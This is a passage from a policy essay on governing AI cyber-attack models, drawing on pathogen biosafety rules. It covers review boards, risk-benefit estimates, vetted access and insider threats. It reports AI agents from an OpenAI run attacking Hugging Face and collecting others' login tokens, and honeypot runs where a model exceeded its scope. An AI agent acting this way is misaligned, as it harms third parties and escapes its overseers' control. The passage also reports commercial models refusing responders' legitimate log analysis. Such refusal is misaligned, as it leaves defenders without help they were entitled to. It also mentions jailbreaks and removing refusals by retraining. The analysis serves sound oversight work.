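Anthropic's policy gave its officer a direct say over both training and release. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is also a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer. He understands the models as well as anyone, and the company would probably comply if he ordered a halt. But he is partly responsible for building the models he reviews. A university could not let a scientist on a review entity judge his or her own project.

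The leaders of Google DeepMind's councils have similar ties. Shane Legg, a co-founder, has led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, has co-chaired the other. In their policies, none of the three companies reserved seats for outsiders among these first reviewers, as NIH does on an IBC, or promised to publish the reviewers' minutes.

### The terms of an outside investigation

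After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study what its agents had done. The terms were generous in some ways. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI let the investigators talk to its staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. On 26 August, METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis and OpenAI published its own 37-page report. METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent for independent investigations.

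But OpenAI limited the study to the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates cover the attack but leave out the 27 June decision to let the run continue and the slow response to the 19 July alert. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of both.

Forlini also points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents, and that the company did not respond to a question about it. The prompt would show what limits, if any, the researchers had set.

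The problem with the dates is that the company under investigation chose them. There may have been a good reason for the choice, since one week of the agents' activity is already a great deal to read, and an investigator free to choose might have started with the same week. A better agreement would let the investigators follow the evidence to earlier or later dates, interview the people who made the decisions, and say publicly if the company refused them anything.

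### Local or outside review?

People inside a laboratory know how it works in practice. An outside reviewer of OpenAI's plans in April might have read that the test environments were isolated and approved the plans, without learning that many runs shared a package server and a login. Local staff can also act immediately. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours, so even the federal board's 30-day urgent review would be too slow in an emergency.

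Local reviewers also have more to lose by refusing approval. A university committee may hesitate to block a colleague's grant. At an AI company, reviewers may own shares whose value depends on the next model, and they know that a competitor may release one first. Even honest reviewers may give the benefit of the doubt to colleagues they know well.

These arguments apply to different decisions. The power to stop a run should belong to a local safety officer who is on duty and doesn't report to the training team. Outsiders can help decide whether to approve a run beforehand, because that decision is less urgent. They can also help decide whether to restart after an alarm, when the team will be impatient to continue. OpenAI restarted its evaluations within days of the server's failure, which left little time for anyone to ask what the agents had been doing on it.

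For planned runs, a company could copy the IBC and put at least two outsiders on its internal committee. The employees could outvote them, but the outsiders would see the plans and could have their objections recorded in the minutes. To limit delays, the company could borrow an idea from NIH's draft and let one trained reviewer approve routine work and send anything doubtful to the full committee. The most dangerous runs would also go to an outside board, whose refusal would have to be binding because otherwise the company would still be deciding for itself.

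Such a board would be hard to staff, because many of the people who understand offensive training work for the companies. Biology has a partial answer to a similar shortage. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* (Caruso, Myatt and Bierer, 2020) describes an agreement that lets several institutions rely on one IBC instead of each reviewing the same project. The aim was to cut delays and duplicated work, but a shared committee also makes better use of a few experts. In AI, a shared reviewer could also help companies find problems they have in common. A reviewer working for all four companies affected by Irregular's faulty set-up could have asked the other three about similar cases as soon as the first came to light.

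Companies will object that a shared board would expose their trade secrets, and they would be right to refuse one that included their competitors' employees. The federal board's administrator is a better example to follow, because it is a federally funded research centre whose staff can handle confidential business information without working for a competitor. The 2026 policy also suggests non-disclosure agreements for local reviewers. A board could keep training methods and unpatched flaws secret while publishing which runs it had reviewed, what it decided and who had voted.

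Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. The 2026 policy's exceptions for security and confidential business information are broad enough that a company choosing its own redactions could hide a lot, and would be tempted to. The board should therefore decide what to withhold, after hearing the company's reasons.

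## How should benefits be weighed against risks?

A review body has to decide whether a project's likely benefits are worth its dangers. For pathogens, the usual tests are whether the benefit is real, whether there is a safer way to get it, and whether it justifies the risk that remains. The second test comes from the Nuremberg Code on medical research. As Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) point out in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, the Code allows experiments that endanger human life only if the humanitarian benefits offset the risks and researchers cannot get those benefits more safely.

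With attack models, it is easier to demonstrate a benefit than it is with pathogens, but harder to put a number on the risk.

### Two estimates for bird flu

Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who later graded the 2024 policy, and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby made one of the first serious attempts to quantify the risk. Their paper, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014), covers experiments that make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads around the world.

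They estimated the first figure from American reports on select agents, which recorded four infections in BSL-3 laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year), or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. For the second they used a range of 5% to 60%, based on simple models and a simulation of laboratory escapes. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory-year.

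To estimate the deaths, they assumed that the new virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past flu pandemics have, and kill 1% to 60% of the people it infected. With 7 billion people, that comes to between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. (The published article gives 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not match its inputs.) They put the average toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, counting the years in which nothing goes wrong.

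Small yearly risks also add up. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories were doing this kind of bird flu research in 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, these laboratories would together have a 1.4% to 13% chance of starting a pandemic within ten years.

Ron Fouchier, whose group in Rotterdam had made bird flu spread between ferrets, thought these figures ignored his laboratory's precautions. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he calculated that an accident there would lead to onward infection less than once in 33 billion years. He started from a lower accident rate, because none of the reported American infections involved a virus, and then reduced the risk in six steps. Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed every step of the calculation in their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission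 between Ferrets”* (2015).

| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Reduction | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 times | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3 times | The accident rate already includes many vaccinated workers, and the vaccine may not work on an altered virus |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 times | The accident rate already includes prompt treatment |
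| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 times | Probably 5 to 8 times, if somebody notices the infection early |
| Quarantine | 100 times | The number is arbitrary, and somebody has to notice the infection |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 times | The experiments were supposed to show what might happen in people |

When put on the same basis, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. The choice of accident rate accounts for a factor of 14, and the six reductions account for the remaining factor of 2.9 million. Fouchier's choice of rate is also less well supported than it seems, because even with no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as 0.15% a year, not far below Lipsitch and Inglesby's 0.2%.

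Fouchier was right that his laboratory was safer than an ordinary one, and his critics agreed that an assessment should allow for this. But he multiplied the risk reductions from each precaution together as if the precautions failed independently. Neither the drugs nor the quarantine can help if nobody notices an infection. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine can reduce the average risk by at most about a factor of ten, however strict it is. None of these precautions would help if staff sent live virus to another laboratory by mistake, as CDC staff once did with anthrax bacteria.

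The argument about ferrets also lowers the estimated benefits. If only a quarter of the viruses made this way are dangerous to people, the risk falls to a quarter of the estimate, but health officials who watch for the same mutations in nature would be tracking a harmless virus three times out of four.

### The Gryphon assessment

During the funding pause, NIH paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for an independent assessment to inform the advisory board's work (NSABB, 2016). Over eight months, Gryphon modelled accidents, outbreaks and deliberate attacks, and interviewed researchers about their laboratory practices and the benefits they expected.

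Casagrande, who led the study, summarised it in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016). The team mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones, which avoids part of the dispute over accident rates because an error in the rate affects both sides of the comparison.

Most alterations mattered less than people had feared. A flu virus would be riskier than any known natural strain only if it spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected. Every other combination of traits carried less global risk than the natural 1918 virus. For the coronaviruses, better transmission was the change that could significantly raise the risk of a pandemic, but no animal model existed for studying it.

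Gryphon calculated how often someone would have to covertly infect the public with a stolen virus for the risk to match that from accidents, so it did not have to guess how often somebody would steal one. It found that once every 50 to 200 years would be enough. Thefts of this kind had happened often enough for Casagrande to recommend giving security as much attention as safety.

The benefits also varied. Some alterations were essential for developing laboratory animals that get sick from coronaviruses the way people do, or for testing whether viruses could become resistant to new drugs. For other purposes, such as studying how a coronavirus adapts to a new species, researchers could also use safer methods, though the altered viruses offered some unique benefits.

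*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses Gryphon's figures to estimate a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in the United States would start a pandemic. The top of that range is 50 times the bottom, which is a much smaller gap than the one between Fouchier and his critics but still too wide to settle a close decision.

### What attack models have found

GPT-6 Cyber has a better record of practical results than most pathogen experiments. It found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox, and OpenAI gave Mozilla tests that reproduced each one. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon afterward, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The model also showed that 30 known Firefox problems were more severe than people had thought.

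The work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was much larger. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (2026) describes an automated process in which agents search the code for flaws, check the ones they find, test whether an attacker could use them, and write patches. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws and developed working exploits for 948 of them, each of which would give an ordinary user greater privileges. The run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices, or about $1,270 per exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol developed 166 exploits with the same tools.

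Anthropic has reported a similar jump in skill. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partway on 29 more. Mozilla had already fixed all of these flaws in the next version of the browser, so the experiment measured the model's ability and did not make Firefox safer.

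Benefits are easier to demonstrate in software than in virology because researchers can test them. An exploit proves that a flaw is real, and researchers can run it again after the repair to check that it fails. A virologist who finds a worrying mutation in ferrets has no comparable test. American health officials have sent teams to Cambodia partly because bird flu samples there carried such mutations, but nobody knows whether those viruses were more dangerous than others. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued in 2014 that nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain in advance.

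The same tests create a hazard, because working exploits are as useful to criminals as to Linux's maintainers. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber also used at least ten previously unknown attack techniques. Attackers may be able to adapt these techniques to other flaws after the original ones are fixed.

### How many flaws get fixed?

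Two useful measures of how much safer a model makes users would be the share of serious flaws it finds that maintainers fix within, say, 90 days of a report, and the number of users who then install the fix. The total number of flaws it finds is a poor measure of users' safety.

Michał Górny, who works on a version of Linux called Gentoo, writes in *The next circle of security hell* (2026) that reports are flooding software projects and that it has become hard for maintainers to keep up. They have to work out which reports matter and whether a proposed fix is correct or breaks something else. A patch written by a model saves some of this work, but a person still has to check it.

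Larger projects seem to be coping better. The Linux kernel's developers used to fix about 500 recorded flaws per release, and TechSpot (2026) reports that the number is now approaching 2,000. OpenAI says the kernel's developers are also working quickly on the flaws from its November run. A small project with one volunteer can't increase its output in the same way.

Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, also reports that a growing share of fixes are incomplete, and attackers can learn from an incomplete patch where to look. Even a good patch can help attackers until users install it. The programmer Anil Madhavapeddy saw attempts to exploit a flaw on his own web server minutes after he posted the fix. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) reports that his own AI agents could then find the exploit when he told them only roughly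 what the flaw was about.

Some fixes also prevent much more harm than others. According to *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), real attacks concentrate on a small share of known flaws. A model that finds 1,000 obscure flaws may therefore prevent less harm than one that finds a single flaw in a widely used login system. Reviewers should give the most credit for repairs to flaws that attackers can reach and would want to use.

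### Are there safer ways?

The most obvious alternative to an attack model is a general model with lighter safeguards. OpenAI already sells this as Daybreak Blue, which gives approved defenders its general models without the outer classifiers. OpenAI says it is suitable for finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins and checking patches. The company recommends that most approved defenders start with Daybreak Blue, which implies that most should not begin with an attack model.

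The general model falls short when a defender needs a full attack. Even with the classifiers off, Sol refused nearly all the advanced offensive requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out. But maintainers can often repair a flaw without a full attack if they know which line of code is wrong and have an input that crashes the program. An exploit is most useful when they doubt that the flaw is serious, which is common when they are sorting through hundreds of reports.

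A laboratory could therefore use a general model to search and an attack model only to settle the doubtful cases. That would produce fewer exploits and give fewer people a reason to use the attack model. It would not remove the danger, since a general model as skilled as GPT-6 Astra is also worth stealing, though a thief would have to retrain it to stop refusing before using it for attacks.

Another alternative is to prove that a program doesn't contain certain kinds of flaw. Programmers write down a property the program should have, and a computer checks every step of a proof that it does. Writing the proof by hand is very slow. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. A model that could write the proofs would make the method practical for many more programs.

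Where this works, it is a better way to get the benefit, because it can rule out a whole class of flaws without producing an exploit. But a proof covers only the properties someone has specified. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistakes. Nobody is close to proving the whole Linux kernel secure, so defenders will have to keep looking for flaws in it.

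The money could also go to repairs. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that an experiment should be compared with other research the same money could pay for, not with doing nothing. The $1.2 million that OpenAI's Linux run cost could have paid several programmers for a year to clear a backlog of reports. For an already overwhelmed project, that would probably do more good than another thousand reports.

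### Reviewing a model like GPT-6 Cyber

Suppose a laboratory proposes to retrain Astra for offensive work, use the new model to search Linux and Firefox for flaws, and then sell access to approved defenders. Before training, reviewers would have only forecasts. They could look at GPT-5.6-Cyber, which beat its parent model on one test of building exploits but not on a harder one. It had also found over 400 kernel flaws that had not yet been fixed. This evidence would justify training a successor in a sealed environment, provided the laboratory agreed in advance how it would compare the new model with Astra.

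After training, the reviewers would have real results to consider.

| Question | What is known | What reviewers would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Is the benefit real? | 81 serious Firefox flaws, with fixes under way; 948 Linux exploits, with patches written | How many fixes users have installed, and how many of the flaws attackers would have used |
| Could a safer model do it? | Astra solved slightly more of Irregular's hacking challenges, but GPT-6 Cyber was better at long tasks | Astra's result on the same Linux search, with lighter safeguards |
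| Will the model stay within its scope? | Violations in 0.07% of honeypot runs, and none with safety instructions | The rate in ordinary use |
| Could somebody steal or misuse it? | The model rarely refuses offensive work, and OpenAI rates its skill Critical | The yearly chance of theft or misuse, and the likely damage |

Reviewers should count only the benefit that the attack model adds. This is the number of serious flaws it finds, multiplied by the share that the general model would have missed and by the share that maintainers repair. If Astra would have missed half of the 948 Linux flaws and maintainers repair them all, GPT-6 Cyber is responsible for 474 repairs. If Astra would have missed only a tenth and maintainers repair one in ten of those, it is responsible for about nine. Reviewers can't tell from the comparison with Sol which case is closer to the truth, because Sol is an older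 model and much worse at hacking than Astra.

The risk is harder to calculate. Lipsitch and Inglesby had 2,044 laboratory-years of accident reports, but no similar record exists for attack models, which have existed in their current form for less than a year. Reviewers could borrow Gryphon's method and ask how unlikely a theft would have to be for the project to be worthwhile. To take invented figures, if the extra repairs prevent $50 million of damage a year and a thief could cause $5 billion of damage, the chance of theft must be below 1% a year. The laboratory would have to show that its security meets that limit.

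They should also ask how much stealing GPT-6 Cyber would add to what a criminal could do anyway. Astra's weights are already on OpenAI's servers, and a thief who took them would get a similarly skilled model. Stealing GPT-6 Cyber instead would save the thief the work of removing Astra's refusals. This extra risk is smaller than the total risk of having such a capable model, but it grows with every machine that holds a copy of GPT-6 Cyber's weights.

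On this evidence, I expect a sensible review body would approve the searches of Firefox and Linux, since the maintainers of both are repairing what the model finds. It could also allow a few customers to use the model for work that Astra refuses to do. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI plans to extend access to every customer approved for its cyber models. The reviewers should delay that extension until OpenAI has run Astra on the same Linux search.

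The approval should also limit the backlog of unrepaired flaws. Before searching a project for flaws, the laboratory would agree with the project's maintainers on how many serious reports they can handle, and it would stop when that many were waiting. It would store the exploits separately from the model and delete each one once nobody needed it to test a repair. After 90 days, the reviewers would check how many fixes had reached users. If few had, the laboratory would have to spend money and use its models on repairs before searching for anything else.

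## Who should be allowed to use an attack model?

A company that sells an attack model has to decide which customers to trust with it. Classifiers can't make this decision, because a penetration tester (somebody a client pays to break into its systems and report the weaknesses) may send the same request as a thief. Companies therefore use vetted access, giving the model only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. The US government has controlled access to dangerous pathogens in a similar way since the 1990s, and its checks go further than the AI companies'.

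### The select agent rules

In 1995 an Ohio man, Larry Wayne Harris, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Prosecutors charged him with fraud because he had given false information to get the bacteria, but no law prevented a private citizen from owning them. Congress ordered controls on transfers in 1996 and extended them to possession and use after the anthrax letters of 2001.

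A laboratory must now register with the government before holding a select agent. The registration lasts up to three years and covers particular agents, rooms and kinds of work. The laboratory names a responsible official, who has the authority to enforce the rules on site and answers to the government for doing so. The FBI checks this official and everyone else who will have access.

Before each shipment of a select agent, the government must confirm that the recipient is registered for that agent and approve the transfer. The recipient must then report its arrival. Laboratories keep an inventory of stored samples and a record of who has handled them. Inspectors can arrive without notice, and anyone who knowingly keeps a select agent without registration can go to prison.

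A useful exception allows a hospital laboratory that unexpectedly finds anthrax in a patient's sample to finish the diagnosis without registering first. The laboratory must report the finding and promptly destroy the sample or send it to a registered laboratory.

Nobody knows how many thefts these rules have prevented, but they have made research more expensive. Dias and colleagues (2010) examined published work on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus and found that each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in American research funding after the 2002 law. The field still grew because the government spent far more on it.

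The rules also failed at Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah. In 2015 officials discovered that Dugway had been sending out live anthrax for years, which its staff believed they had killed with radiation. The samples reached nearly 200 laboratories. The rules did not cover dead bacteria, so nobody had to approve the shipments.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's schemes

OpenAI controls access to its Daybreak programme through identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on use and formal legal statements from customers that they meet the conditions. Since September, it has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small device without which a stolen password is useless.

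Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier. OpenAI no longer extends Blue's lighter safeguards to its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which need Daybreak Red, a tier open only to organisations. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval and a security set-up that OpenAI has verified, and programs can reach it only from approved network addresses.

Even after approval, the usual safeguards apply until an administrator enables the lighter ones for particular staff or projects. Customers may use the lighter safeguards only for their own organisation's work. According to OpenAI's developer page, they also can't retrain the Red model, so they can't train away any remaining refusals.

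Anthropic's Claude Mythos is a family of general models, so it is not strictly an attack model, but Anthropic has the same problem of choosing users. In October the company merged its two access programmes into one with three tiers. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models block most cybersecurity work. All three tiers include Mythos, with safeguards that depend on the work:

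- **Defense Access** covers incident response, the analysis of malicious software and the checking of reported flaws. Individuals can apply.
- **Red Team Access** adds exploit development and authorised attacks. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users.
- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids and flight software, and allows up to 25 users.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide for applicants, prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. In 2025, Google offered its experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, only to selected organisations and professionals for research.

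| Control | Select agents | OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber | Anthropic's Red Team tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Registers with the government for named agents and rooms | Needs Red approval, then separate approval for the model | Submits proof of its security work |
| Person in charge | Responsible official, whom the FBI has checked | Administrator, who chooses staff and projects | Administrator, who adds people from the approved team |
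| Individual users | FBI check on each person | The organisation selects them | The organisation attests that it does background checks |
| Passing it on | Government approves each transfer | Internal use only; partners have a separate programme | Separate approval for each service to clients |
| Records | Inventory and access log | Monitoring of use | Stored data and human review of alerts, with some exemptions |
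| Inspection | Government visits, sometimes without notice | OpenAI verifies the security set-up | Software checks some settings; the organisation attests to others |
| Breaking the rules | Loss of registration, fines or prison | Loss of access | Loss of access |

The largest gap is in the checks on individual users. The government screens each person who handles a select agent, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI leave most of this screening to their customers. A customer that screens its staff carelessly could give access to someone the company would have rejected.

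The companies do better at enforcing technical rules. In Anthropic's developer console, if an organisation exceeds its limit on Red Team users, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit. A biology inspector might not discover an unauthorised user until the next visit. But software can't confirm that a background check took place, so the companies should occasionally ask for evidence.

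### How vetted access can fail

An impostor may be approved to use an attack model. A small testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval. They would deter a casual criminal, but an intelligence service could meet them by setting up a front company and waiting a year.

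A thief may instead take over a genuine account. This is a realistic danger, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face collected other people's login tokens. Anthropic requires login methods that don't work on a fake website, and makes customers replace or switch off the long-lived keys that programs use to log in. OpenAI's list of approved addresses would block a thief who tried to use a stolen key from elsewhere. These measures help little if the thief controls an employee's computer, because the requests then come from the right network and a logged-in account.

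Approved users can also exceed their authority. A tester with permission to attack one company's website might also attack its supplier's, and the requests to the model could look the same. Anthropic requires in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. For unusual targets, Anthropic could also ask to see the written authorisation before allowing the most dangerous steps.

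These risks grow with the number of customers. If each approved organisation has a 1% chance each year of losing control of an account, and the losses are independent, then with 100 organisations the chance of at least one loss in a given year is about 63%. This is a reason to keep the most permissive tier small even if every applicant is honest.

The company can close a hijacked account at once, but the thief keeps any exploits already produced, so the speed of detection matters.

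Restricting who can use an attack model also does nothing to control general models. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra with safeguards to people who have not been through Daybreak, although it rates the model's hacking ability Critical. People treat a general model with safeguards as safe, as they do a sample of killed anthrax, but the step meant to make it safe may have failed. If a jailbreak defeats the safeguards, the user gets much of the ability that the restrictions were meant to withhold. Companies should therefore test a general model's safeguards as carefully as they check applicants for its restricted version.

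### What exclusion cost Hugging Face

Hugging Face's staff had to examine a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruders had done. They first sent the material to leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and exploit code. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused a large part of the work.

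The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the days they would normally have needed. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) calls the case the strongest argument yet that unequal access to models harms security. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, went further, telling Fortune (2026) that proprietary models are dangerous to rely on during an attack and that defenders need open models they can use "without asking anyone’s permission". Delangue's company makes money from hosting open models, but his complaint is fair, because the safeguards treated responders as attackers when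 they were trying to read evidence of an attack.

Hugging Face itself says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. That is good advice for a technology company, but a small hospital may not have the computers or the expertise to run such a model.

Anthropic's Defense tier now covers this sort of work, and the company aims to answer applications within two days. But the agents at Hugging Face needed only hours, so an organisation that waits until it is under attack to apply will probably get its answer too late.

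AI companies could adopt something like the hospital exception in the select agent rules. A victim of a cyberattack would confirm its identity through a known contact, and the company would loosen the model's safeguards for a few days, only for reading logs and explaining malicious code. Criminals might fake an emergency, so this access should not include writing exploits. The victim would later report how it had used the model.

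### If anyone can download a model, why restrict one?

Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in August 2026, again with downloadable weights. Irregular tested it in October on 13 simulated multi-step attacks, and it completed three at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was Irregular's best result for an open model, and GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks.

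One objection to vetting is that it mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules. A criminal can use a model like GLM-5.3 without proving their identity, while a defender has to wait for approval to use Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber. The objection is strong for simpler attacks, which GLM-5.3 can already carry out.

This argument is weaker for long attacks, where the restricted American models are still ahead. GPT-6 Astra did much better in Irregular's earlier assessment, completing nine of ten scenarios, though the two sets of scenarios were not identical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. Anthropic found a much smaller gap when it asked models to develop working attacks on software flaws. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%.

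These results may all be right, because small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 50 steps, each of which must succeed. A model that completes each step 99% of the time finishes the attack about 60% of the time, while a model that completes each step 95% of the time finishes about 8% of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, but two models with similar scores on a test of one skill can still differ greatly in what they can do over several hours.

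A four-month lead over open models is long enough to repair many flaws. Anthropic's partners used its restricted models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher. If maintainers repair a flaw within 90 days of its discovery, users have about a month to install the fix before an open model catches up. If the repair takes six months, an open model catches up about two months before the fix is ready.

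The select agent rules face a similar objection, since anthrax bacteria occur naturally in soil. But the rules still make it harder to get a well-studied, deadly strain. When the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody fell ill. Attackers who have to use an inferior substitute may fail.

A restriction should end when it stops delaying attackers. Every few months, the company and an outside tester could compare the restricted model with the best open one on the same long attacks. Once the open model does about as well, the company should relax its access rules. It could keep monitoring accounts, because catching a criminal who uses a commercial model is still worthwhile.

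### Who decides, and who gets left out?

The companies that develop attack models mostly decide who can use them. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion makes sense when access is scarce, but it favours large security firms over a town's water company, which protects only itself. Anthropic vets members of its Specialized tier jointly with the US government and decides on the other tiers alone.

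Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A laboratory that loses its select agent registration can appeal to the government. AI companies need a similar appeals process, decided by someone outside the sales and product teams, because they could otherwise shut out a competitor or critic without giving a convincing reason. They should also publish how many applicants they accept and reject, by organization size and country.

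Small organisations have trouble producing the required proof. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must show that its organisation has a mature security programme, for example with a recognised security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. Independent researchers can't apply at all, however good they are. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. This helps those who can't afford the models, but OpenAI warns that a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access.

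Many of them will do best to hire someone who already has approval. Axios reported that OpenAI lets companies including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build its cyber models into their products and services. Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, the approved firm's staff operate the model and review its work, and the client receives only the finished results. A small hospital could get its network tested this way without holding an account that a thief could steal. It would still have to pay the firm, so some of the credits should go toward such services.

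Foreign organisations can take part, but their access depends on American policy as well as their own conduct. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to Glasswing, its earlier programme for Mythos. Anthropic said it intended to keep including organisations overseas. The export-control directive of June, however, shut out foreign users of Mythos 5 whatever checks they had passed. A foreign electricity company that wants Specialized Access must also satisfy the US government, which may require sharing details of the company's weaknesses. Such a company would be wise to keep a second model that the US government can't switch off, even if it is less capable.

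## How can a laboratory guard against its own people?

Some employees of an AI company could do more harm than a dishonest customer. A customer uses an attack model through an account that the company can close, but an employee may be able to copy the weights. Biologists have worried about dangerous colleagues since the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI blamed on a government scientist.

### The anthrax letters

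In September and October 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes a seven-year investigation of more than 1,000 possible suspects. Genetic tests led the FBI to a flask of spores that the microbiologist Bruce Ivins had made and looked after at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. Investigators ruled out everyone else with access to the flask and concluded that Ivins had acted alone. He died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

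In 2011 a National Research Council committee reviewed the science and found that the genetic evidence was consistent with Ivins's flask as the source but less conclusive than the Justice Department had claimed. The committee took no position on his guilt. The FBI replied that its case also rested on other evidence, such as the unusual hours Ivins had spent in the laboratory at night before the mailings.

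A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later studied Ivins's medical records with a court's permission, and concluded that his history should have kept him from working with anthrax. In 2000 he had told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. He had also reported some of his symptoms to army medical staff, who did not follow up. The panel knew the FBI's conclusion, which probably made the warning signs look clearer than they had at the time. But several people had each known something worrying, and nobody had combined the information.

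### Checks on people who handle pathogens

The FBI checks people with access to select agents for specific grounds for exclusion, such as a serious criminal record, illegal drug use or commitment to a mental institution. This check would probably have cleared Ivins in 2001, and he kept his access to anthrax for several years after the checks began.

In 2012 the government added stricter rules for Tier 1 agents, the select agents most suited to deliberate misuse, which include anthrax and Ebola virus. An institution must assess whether a person is suitable before granting access and keep assessing them afterward. It must also give staff a way to report worrying behaviour in themselves or their colleagues. Each institution designs its own assessment. The army's reliability programme goes further, with drug tests and reviews of medical and personnel records. Some laboratories also have a two-person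 rule, under which nobody works alone with the most dangerous agents.

There is little evidence that these programmes stop attacks. The government's biosecurity advisory board looked for evidence in 2009, found hardly any, and advised against a national programme like the army's. Attacks by insiders are so rare that nobody could tell from attack statistics whether a programme had prevented one. The military's older programme for nuclear weapons removed thousands of people a year during the 1970s, but we don't know whether any of them would have done harm.

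Dangerous employees are also hard to identify because they are rare. Suppose one of 1,000 employees is a thief, and an assessment catches 80% of thieves but wrongly fails 5% of honest people. It would fail about 50 honest employees and still have a one-in-five chance of missing the thief. If only 20 people had access, the same assessment would wrongly fail about one. Reducing the number of people with access therefore helps more than slightly improving the assessment, and it is fairer.

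Scientists object that staff may avoid treatment for depression if they think they will lose their jobs over it, and that reporting colleagues damages the trust a laboratory needs when something goes wrong. They also point out that a two-person rule puts a second person at risk of infection, which is a strong objection in a BSL-4 laboratory but doesn't apply to work on a computer.

### What could an insider take?

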